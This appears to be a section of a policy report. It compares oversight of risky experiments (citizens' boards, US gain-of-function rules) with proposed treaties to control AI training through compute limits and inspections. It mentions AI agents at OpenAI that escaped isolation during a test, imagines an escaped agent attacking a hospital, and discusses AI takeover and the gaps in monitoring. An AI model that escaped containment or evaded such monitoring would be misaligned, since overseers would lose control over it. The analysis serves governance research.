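A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can harm people anywhere, so research on dangerous pathogens resembles AI training more closely than embryo research does. Americans have argued for fifty years about how to control such research. The government has mostly left the decision to the agencies that fund the work, and has never set up an independent body to license each project, as Britain did for embryo research. But one of the earliest reviews took place in a single city, where residents heard the evidence.

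### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 scientists at Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to join DNA from different organisms and put it into living cells, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Nobody was sure whether a bacterium altered in this way could cause disease outside the laboratory. Residents packed City Hall for a hearing on 23 June, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by another three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the moratorium covered only the experiments that federal guidelines confined to "P3" and "P4" laboratories, the two types with the strictest physical containment.

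The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan appointed nine laypeople and gave them two months, The Harvard Crimson reported. He had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral members because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. The board met twice a week and took about four months. Cambridge Day, which counts only seven members, lists among them a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research. They heard arguments from both sides, much as a jury would.

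In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the federal guidelines and some extra local conditions. Scientists on both sides of the dispute praised its work, according to The Harvard Crimson. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted a complete ban. When his amendment failed, he joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's proposals (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). A standing citizens' committee then took over supervising the research. In 1980 the council revived the original board to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980).

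The board shows that people without scientific training can reach a sensible conclusion about a technical risk if they have enough time and hear both sides. The board only advised the elected council, which made the decision, so voters could hold somebody responsible. The moratorium also kept scientists from settling the matter by starting the riskier experiments while the board was still meeting.

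There are reasons to be cautious about copying this citizens' board for AI. Cambridge Day observes that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument. They also had the better evidence, but residents facing an AI company's staff and lawyers might find it hard to tell a polished argument from a well-supported one. Four months is also too long to spend on each AI test. A citizens' board would be better suited to deciding which kinds of experiment a community will accept, with officials applying those decisions to individual tests.

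### Bird flu in ferrets

Federal officials faced more dangerous experiments in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily among them.

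The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The public argument began only when the teams were ready to publish. A federal advisory board first asked journals to leave out the details, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions in full. The viruses already existed when the board reviewed the papers, so it could limit who learned the method but could not prevent the experiments. OpenAI's decision to shelve its Astra model also came too late to prevent the experiment, because the model had already been trained.

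Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, accidents at federal laboratories raised alarm again. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes two of them. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved an enhanced virus, but both showed that leading laboratories make simple mistakes.

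In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Such experiments are one form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause lasted until 2017. During that time, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and developed a permanent review system.

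### Putting a number on the risk

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific carried out the study, which ran to more than 1,000 pages and had three chapters on risk and one on benefits, according to biosafetynow's *New USG DURC policy*. Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, partly because there was little good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Such a comparison can show that an altered virus would make an accident much worse, but not whether an accident is likely enough to justify forbidding the experiment.

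Scientists on each side of the dispute did publish absolute estimates, and these were extremely far apart. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby started from past infections in high-containment laboratories:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads widely

They estimated that one laboratory has about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year, and that an infection has a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying these gives a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. A pandemic of such a virus could kill tens of millions to more than a billion people, so they calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of one laboratory's work.

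Fouchier replied that the record of ordinary laboratories did not apply to his, which had extra containment and vaccinated its staff. After allowing for these and other safeguards, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of laboratory work.

Both estimates depend on assumptions that are difficult to test. An average across many laboratories may overstate the risk at a very careful one. But Fouchier could reach such a tiny number only by multiplying the effects of several safeguards, which is valid only if they fail independently. A badly trained or exhausted worker might cause several to fail at once.

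For AI, the size of the disagreement matters more than which side was right. These experts knew the pathogen and had decades of accident records, yet their estimates differed by a factor of at least 100,000. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents that escape from tests. An authority that waited for experts to agree on the probability of disaster would probably never decide anything, so the law should specify what happens when they disagree.

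### How the 2017 framework worked

In 2016 the federal advisory board concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for that review in 2017. It covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The framework excluded surveillance, vaccine production and natural viruses.

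The department reviewed a project only if an agency considering funding it referred it. In practice, every referral came from NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID. A group of HHS officials then assessed the project against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

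The group reviewed only four projects while the framework was active, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process. Two were flu projects that had begun before the pause. The group accepted them with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIAID released the money in 2019. The other two were referred in 2019 and 2024, and ASPR records that the group found their enhancement work unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

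GAO gave a different account of the 2019 project when it examined the framework. It reported that the group had found the project acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH had then funded a revised version without the enhancement work. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund. Reason (2025) wrote that the panel had let almost every experiment proceed without modification, which also conflicts with ASPR's record. If HHS had published its reasons, as the HFEA did when it approved genome editing, there would be much less confusion.

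### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. Under it, researchers would have assessed their own work first, and funding agencies would still have chosen which experiments received the strictest review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear which rules applied in the meantime.

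NIH cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the others, according to the University of Maine, which relayed the agency's notice to its researchers. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, was due within 120 days but took more than fourteen months and was published on 20 July 2026.

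The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. A new independent body reviews research that might produce such an outcome, and is supposed to report within 90 days.

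| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies a risky project | The funding agency | The researcher and institution, in writing, with checks by the funding agency |
| Who reviews it | HHS officials, whose names are secret | One independent body, whose members must be named |
| Who decides | The funding agency | The funding agency, which may not fund banned research |
| What the public sees | Short accounts of reviews, with details of funded projects | A yearly report on the body's recommendations, without sensitive details |
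| Research without federal money | Not covered | Institutions that receive federal life science funding must report it; others are only encouraged to follow the rules |

The system was still incomplete in early December 2026. Agencies were supposed to establish the review body by 18 October and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November. ASPR listed no reviews under the new policy on its page and promised details of the body "at a later date". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had told researchers in July that projects already flagged would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place.

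### What counts as a dangerous experiment

Every version of these rules has depended on someone deciding in advance whether an experiment is dangerous. The 2017 test of "reasonably anticipated" left much room for interpretation. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Under the first reading, a project with a 40 per cent chance of producing a pandemic virus would not need a review. NIAID told its staff to refer doubtful cases, but HHS gave its agencies no common standard.

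In 2016, during the funding pause, EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with Chinese scientists, proposed combining parts of different viruses and testing whether the results could infect animals and human cells. NIH managers sent the plan to a committee, which found the experiments "technically not covered" by the pause, according to emails described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. One member reasoned that adding "just one gene" should be fine. The managers noticed the proposal, so the failure, if it was one, lay in the committee's narrow reading of the rule.

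By 2023, the advisory board wanted a wider definition. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports the board's warning that requiring a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could cause officials to overlook some dangerous work. The 2026 policy is much broader, covering outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" but excluding those that are possible but highly unlikely. However, even a highly unlikely outcome can be worth reviewing if it might kill millions of people.

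A review of AI experiments would have almost the same weakness, because a company that wants to proceed has a strong incentive to say it expects no danger. Compute thresholds depend less on the company's own predictions, but they miss dangerous small experiments.

Cambridge's council based its moratorium on the level of containment an experiment required, rather than on predictions about which altered bacteria would be harmful. An AI regulator could similarly require approval for any experiment that gave a model internet access, let it run for days without supervision or used it to train a successor. An inspector could check for these conditions beforehand. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet when they were supposed to be isolated, so the regulator would also have to test whether the isolation worked.

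The 2026 policy has a useful rule for experiments that become dangerous after they begin. Researchers must continually reassess their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI might have required OpenAI to halt its test in late May, but only if its staff had recognised what they were seeing.

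### What broad rules stop

Scientists object that a definition broad enough to cover every dangerous experiment will also cover a lot of useful work. About half of 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Officials also halted some research on antibodies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the magazine that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict because its wording was so uncertain.

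The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The ferret studies, for example, identified mutations that could help H5N1 spread through the air, and scientists who know which mutations to look for may be able to spot a more dangerous strain earlier. H5N1 has infected dairy cattle in the United States since 2024, and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) counts 41 human cases linked to dairy herds by December 2025.

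Experts disagree about how much this knowledge has helped in practice. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said such research had advanced the understanding of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the others argued that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear in nature. GAO found broad agreement about the risks, but none of the literature it reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. Some of the sources and two of the experts raised the possibility that Covid-19 had resulted from it.

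Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that the older system was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that each policy had taken years of consultation. But it reviewed only four projects in about seven years, and rigour on paper does not count for much if so few projects are reviewed. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on research that others could misuse. Most of these would not have created a pandemic virus, but if the new body had to review even a tenth of that number, it would have 20 to 30 cases a year, around forty times the old rate. It would need many more reviewers, or scientists would face long delays.

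A broad definition would cause the same problem in AI. A rule covering any experiment that "could" make a model more dangerous would include most attempts to make it more useful. It would also include much safety research, since testers often have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. A regulator could reduce the burden by approving standard safety tests as a group and reviewing only unusual ones individually. It should also have a deadline for replacing any temporary pause with new rules. The biologists' projects were still on hold about eighteen months after NIH suspended them, partly because officials missed their own deadline for writing the new rules.

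### The funder's interest and the secret reviewers

NIH had an interest in approving the research it reviewed, because it had already judged the science worth funding. But there is no public record of NIAID funding enhancement work that the HHS group had rejected. The more serious problem was that the group could review only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and nobody outside those agencies could check how many they should have referred.

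The 2026 policy partly fixes this. Funding agencies must send the new body researchers' statements about potentially dangerous work, including statements that a project is harmless. The body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements claiming harmlessness each year. If it audited the full 25 per cent, chosen at random, a researcher who wrongly cleared four projects in a year would have about a 68 per cent chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75⁴). However, the body can only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides. A bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would create an independent board for high-risk research. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. According to GAO, the bills introduced in March 2025 would give such a board the power to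 approve federal funding as well as review it.

The conflict of interest is worse in AI than it was at NIH, because an AI company hopes to profit from the experiments it judges, whereas NIH had no shareholders. Random audits would help whoever makes the final decision. An AI regulator could examine the logs from a random sample of the tests that a company had classed as harmless, instead of letting the company choose which ones to disclose.

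HHS kept its reviewers' names secret, a weakness that an AI authority could avoid. It did so partly because some staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a serious reason, but GAO said HHS could have described the reviewers' qualifications without identifying them. Because of the secrecy, GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. The 2026 policy requires the new body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

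An AI regulator would have particular reason to publish this information because experts in frontier models often hold shares in AI companies, used to work for one or hope to work for one. If staff faced threats, the regulator could withhold their names and still publish their financial interests and the reasons for each decision.

### Research without federal money

Federal review of these experiments has always worked mainly through grants. An agency can refuse to pay, or cut off a university that breaks the rules, but a company using its own money has little to lose. The federal advisory board recommended in 2016 that the government consider ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it. Ten years later, according to the new policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research still requires further legislation. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly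 encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and warned that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal funding later.

One important exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens, including the 1918 flu virus and Ebola. It also applies to private laboratories, because it regulates possession rather than funding. Laboratories must register, and the CDC inspects them. But a list works badly for a pathogen that has just emerged or that nobody has made yet. When Covid-19 appeared, HHS officials worried that listing the virus would burden the clinics and testing sites dealing with the pandemic.

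The federal guidelines on recombinant DNA were binding only as a condition of NIH funding. In 1977, the Cambridge City Council extended them to private research by writing them into a local ordinance, which covered any institution that proposed to use recombinant DNA in the city. The ordinance was already in place when companies became interested in manufacturing with the technique.

Private companies do almost all frontier AI training, so a system based on research grants would leave out nearly every experiment that matters. A legislature can avoid this weakness by regulating the companies directly, as the American states and the European Union have done. An AI law could also regulate possession, as the Select Agent Program does, by requiring anyone who controls enough chips for a frontier training run to register and accept inspections.

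Such a law would still apply only within one jurisdiction. A Harvard biologist who disliked Cambridge's rules in 1977 would have had to move a laboratory to another city. An AI company that rents data centres in several countries could move its next training run much more easily.

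## Proposals for an international authority over AI training

A national regulator can stop a training run only where its law applies. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that would use weak safety rules to attract AI companies, much as tax havens attract profits. A frontier training run is harder to move than money because it needs so much power. Belfield projects that the largest runs of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Few countries could supply that much power at short notice, and none could hide it. But a company that already rents large data centres in several countries would only have to choose a data centre in a different country, and a government that wanted the investment might welcome the run.

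### Can one country act alone?

Strict rules in one country also leave foreign competitors free to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but no other country did, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

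The main counterargument is that Chinese companies copy or steal from American ones, so slowing the leaders slows everyone. This is plausible, but it doesn't add much to the six months. During an American pause, Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on the market. They would run out of better models to copy only after catching up, and nobody knows how fast they would then progress by themselves. A pause by one country would therefore use up its lead while probably slowing the race as a whole. That is worthwhile for a government that mainly fears somebody will build a model nobody can control, but it looks like a bad trade-off for one that mainly fears China getting ahead.

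Slowing down is easier to defend than stopping, because the leaders stay ahead for longer and the models available to copy improve more slowly. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and moving to international ones as early as possible. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research computing might gain a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

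### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. They have written the full text of a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that research could take decades, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the wait.

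The treaty would sort training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report and written approval |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for activities such as safety tests and medical technology |

The agreement's upper limit for a training run is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit, so the agreement would end frontier training, and the permits would cover only smaller runs. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10^23 operations.

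Suppose Brazil had joined the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, and a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations. Brazil would report the run in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff, and give it access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body could examine intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. Like the HFEA, this authority could both issue permits and stop work it had approved.

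Inspectors would enforce the limits by keeping track of chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time they need for a training run is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that needed a permit, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

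Companies could keep running existing models in the monitored data centres. Inspectors could tell this apart from training partly by measuring power use and traffic between chips, or repeating some of the declared computations. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to find data centres with around 10,000 chips, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be very hard.

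Better training methods could make these limits ineffective. The paper cites a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match GPT-4 in less than three years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training methods and AI chips. Officials might interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research but consider it necessary. These restrictions may be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

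The draft treaty, written in 2025, is outdated in leaving the use of existing models mostly alone. At the time, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. The draft warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, controls would have to cover the use of models as well as training. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that this point is close or already here. The treaty would also need rules for dangerous tests of existing models, since a company could run a poorly isolated agent without training anything.

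### Vetoes and breaches

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would appoint the head of the Technical Body and could dismiss them. Every positive decision would need both governments' consent, and either government could veto the Technical Body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the computation limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

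The veto is most damaging when one of the two governments is the suspect. A country that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and a member under suspicion would still get a vote, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The same rule would strengthen MIRI's draft, because on a two-member council both governments would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

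The two governments could partly make up for this by spying on each other. Each would run its own verification programme and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member country with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could take "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres. The country taking action would have to say publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the action afterwards.

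These actions could also target countries that had never signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries outside it, and most would dispute that a training run justifies an air strike. If the United States or China were the suspect, the council could not reach a finding without that country's consent, and the other might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

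### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different deal, called Plan A, through a story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project recommends the deal but does not forecast it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

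*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that begins with every country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world stopping new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under agreed restrictions. The pause is not permanent because, according to the summary, it would probably collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. MIRI's draft is open to both objections, although its restrictions are meant to end once superintelligence can be built safely.

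Under Plan A, companies would have to make all their AI research public, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and everyone else could check what they were doing. The summary estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

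The United States and China would enforce the deal by each being able to disable or destroy the other's new chips. Each might control switches that could disable the other's data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival country could destroy the chips without starting a world war.

The plan gives much less detail about how governments would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue by phone until they agree on a ban. The general rule is to ban a practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that governments would be unlikely to make their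 economies vulnerable to a rival without first agreeing how to settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the current situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure.

The reply is fair but incomplete, because the missing procedure affects safety as well as diplomacy. The critic notes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. But experts would probably disagree about whether a training run had become dangerous, as they did over bird flu in ferrets. A government might then destroy its rival's chips over a false alarm, or for an unrelated reason such as a trade dispute. MIRI's rule that both inspectors must approve a run is crude, but everyone would know whether they had approved it.

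### The nuclear comparison

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, inspect data centres and companies, and help spread the benefits of AI. National regulators would keep any power to approve training runs. Only countries that met the standards could import advanced AI chips. He thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies than with China, because of general hostility, fear of espionage and Chinese objections to existing chip controls.

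This division of labour follows the nuclear one closely. National regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, license reactors, while IAEA inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If they find a problem, the agency's board of governors can refer it to the UN Security Council. People who want "an IAEA for AI" to veto training runs are therefore asking for a power that the IAEA has never had.

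Governments once considered giving an international body similar power over nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations an authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. No country would have been able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much weaker compromise.

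In some respects AI would be easier to inspect than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost access to new ones would gradually fall behind. The threat of cutting off access is weaker against China, which makes some AI chips of its own.

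In other respects, AI would be harder to oversee than nuclear material. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, so limits on it would soon be out of date. Nuclear inspectors can use much the same limits for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. They can also weigh the material they find, whereas an inspector at a data centre could establish how much computation a company had used but learn little from that about whether its next experiment is safe.

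The IAEA also took about thirteen years after its founding to agree its model rules for full inspections, in the early 1970s. Even with those rules in place, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency could start with remote checks and published company documents, as Belfield suggests, but thirteen years is longer than the whole delay AI Futures plans, from 2029 to 2040.

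Belfield would have his agency also promote AI, following the example of the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy. Help with computing and training would give poorer countries a reason to join. But combining promotion with oversight failed at the Atomic Energy Commission, and an agency that wanted members to build more AI might be slow to report that one of them was doing it dangerously. This conflict would be less serious for a body that only inspected than for one that also approved experiments.

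### What governments have agreed

The most important commitment of 2026 came from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, when China and the US promised a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next talks were due in November. Officials had already discussed early warnings of threats in New York before the summit (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

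*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence." In the sentences quoted, neither government defines an incident or promises to report one. Governments can also share only what they know over a hotline, so it would have done little in early July, when OpenAI itself did not understand what its agents were doing. In a similar case, it could help a few days later if a foreign government mistook an escaped agent for a deliberate attack.

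MIRI's own plan for reaching a treaty in stages includes a similar channel in its second stage, along with advance notice of major training runs. Such notice would be a sensible next step because neither country would have to give the other a veto. But Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two countries should build some trust through smaller exchanges before even discussing red lines and limits on releases. It proposes starting with narrow technical risks on which each side can share its methods.

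Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, authority and knowledge of model testing often lie with different people. If an American negotiator promised to limit training runs, no domestic regulator would currently have the power to enforce the limit.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight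 within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, but no country is obliged to act on his request.

| Arrangement | Could it approve an experiment? | Could it verify a limit? | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Yes, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Yes | The United States and China, if they agree |
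| Plan A | No, but governments could bargain over what each would allow | Yes, countries check each other | Governments, by bargaining |
| Belfield's agency | No, national regulators could | Yes | Member countries, which can withhold chips |
| US–China incident channel | No | No, it only carries reports | Nobody |
| Paris Call | No | No, it promises testing and alerts | Nobody |

### Two governments and everyone else

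Under MIRI's draft agreement, a Brazilian university could not appeal if a Chinese inspector refused its training run. Brazil's government could complain to a council, but only the United States and China would have seats on it. Brazil could also recommend amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Chinese citizens could not vote out either government. American voters could at least replace the president whose officials sat on the council, though they could not remove a Chinese inspector who had blocked an American project.

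Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can act quickly and because no agreement would work without its two member countries. They are open to adding other powerful states. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous for democracy, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it doesn't show that two governments should hold every vote. The council could also exempt projects from the limits, so the two members could agree to allow each other's work while still forbidding everyone else's.

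Plan A would spread power more widely in principle, because dozens of companies in several countries could reach the frontier and the public could see how they trained their models. In practice, weighting countries by bargaining power would give most of the influence to the same two governments. The critic doubts that China would accept a system in which smaller democracies could outvote it. The critic is also alarmed that monitors' access to the data centres would let officials read most of what people asked AI models to do. The author who replied said that the plan would still work if much more of this use were kept private.

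Belfield's agency would be the least remote, because a company refused permission to train would be dealing with its own country's regulator. But it would let only some countries buy advanced chips, and he expects importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced the same complaint for decades, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to the rest.

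People who worry about AI can still disagree about who should control it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Those people might support a slowdown but not want Chinese officials to inspect American data centres.

National governments are not accountable to everyone their decisions affect. If an AI agent escaped from an American experiment and attacked a Brazilian hospital, Brazilians would have had no vote on the experiment, whether a company or an American regulator had approved it. An international body could give Brazil a say, but only if Brazil had a seat. A council with rotating members from other regions would be slower to agree, and the United States and China might refuse to join it. They might find it easier to accept a narrower right for other countries to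 see the reasons for each decision and have an independent panel review a refusal.

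## The cases compared: who decides, on whose evidence, and who can hold them to account

No two of the seven cases answer the three questions about a risky experiment in quite the same way.

| Case | Who decides | On whose evidence | Who can hold the decider to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic deciding alone | The chief executive, or staff on call during a test | The company's own | The board and large shareholders |
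| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Still the company | Mostly the company's, with some tests by METR | The board and large shareholders, while METR can publish criticism |
| US control without a statute | The Commerce Secretary or unnamed officials | Classified tests and an unpublished assessment | The president, Congress by asking questions, and the courts if a company sues |
| The three bills in Congress | The Commerce Secretary or a new regulator in the same department | Licensed private verifiers or government evaluators | The president and Congress, and the courts under FRONTIER |
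| British embryo research | The HFEA's licence committee | The applicant, outside scientists and inspectors | Parliament, the health secretary and, for refused applicants, an appeals committee and the High Court |
| American research on dangerous pathogens | The agency that funds the work | Researchers, their institutions and a federal review body | The president and Congress |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China jointly | Inspectors from both countries and intelligence agencies | Each other |

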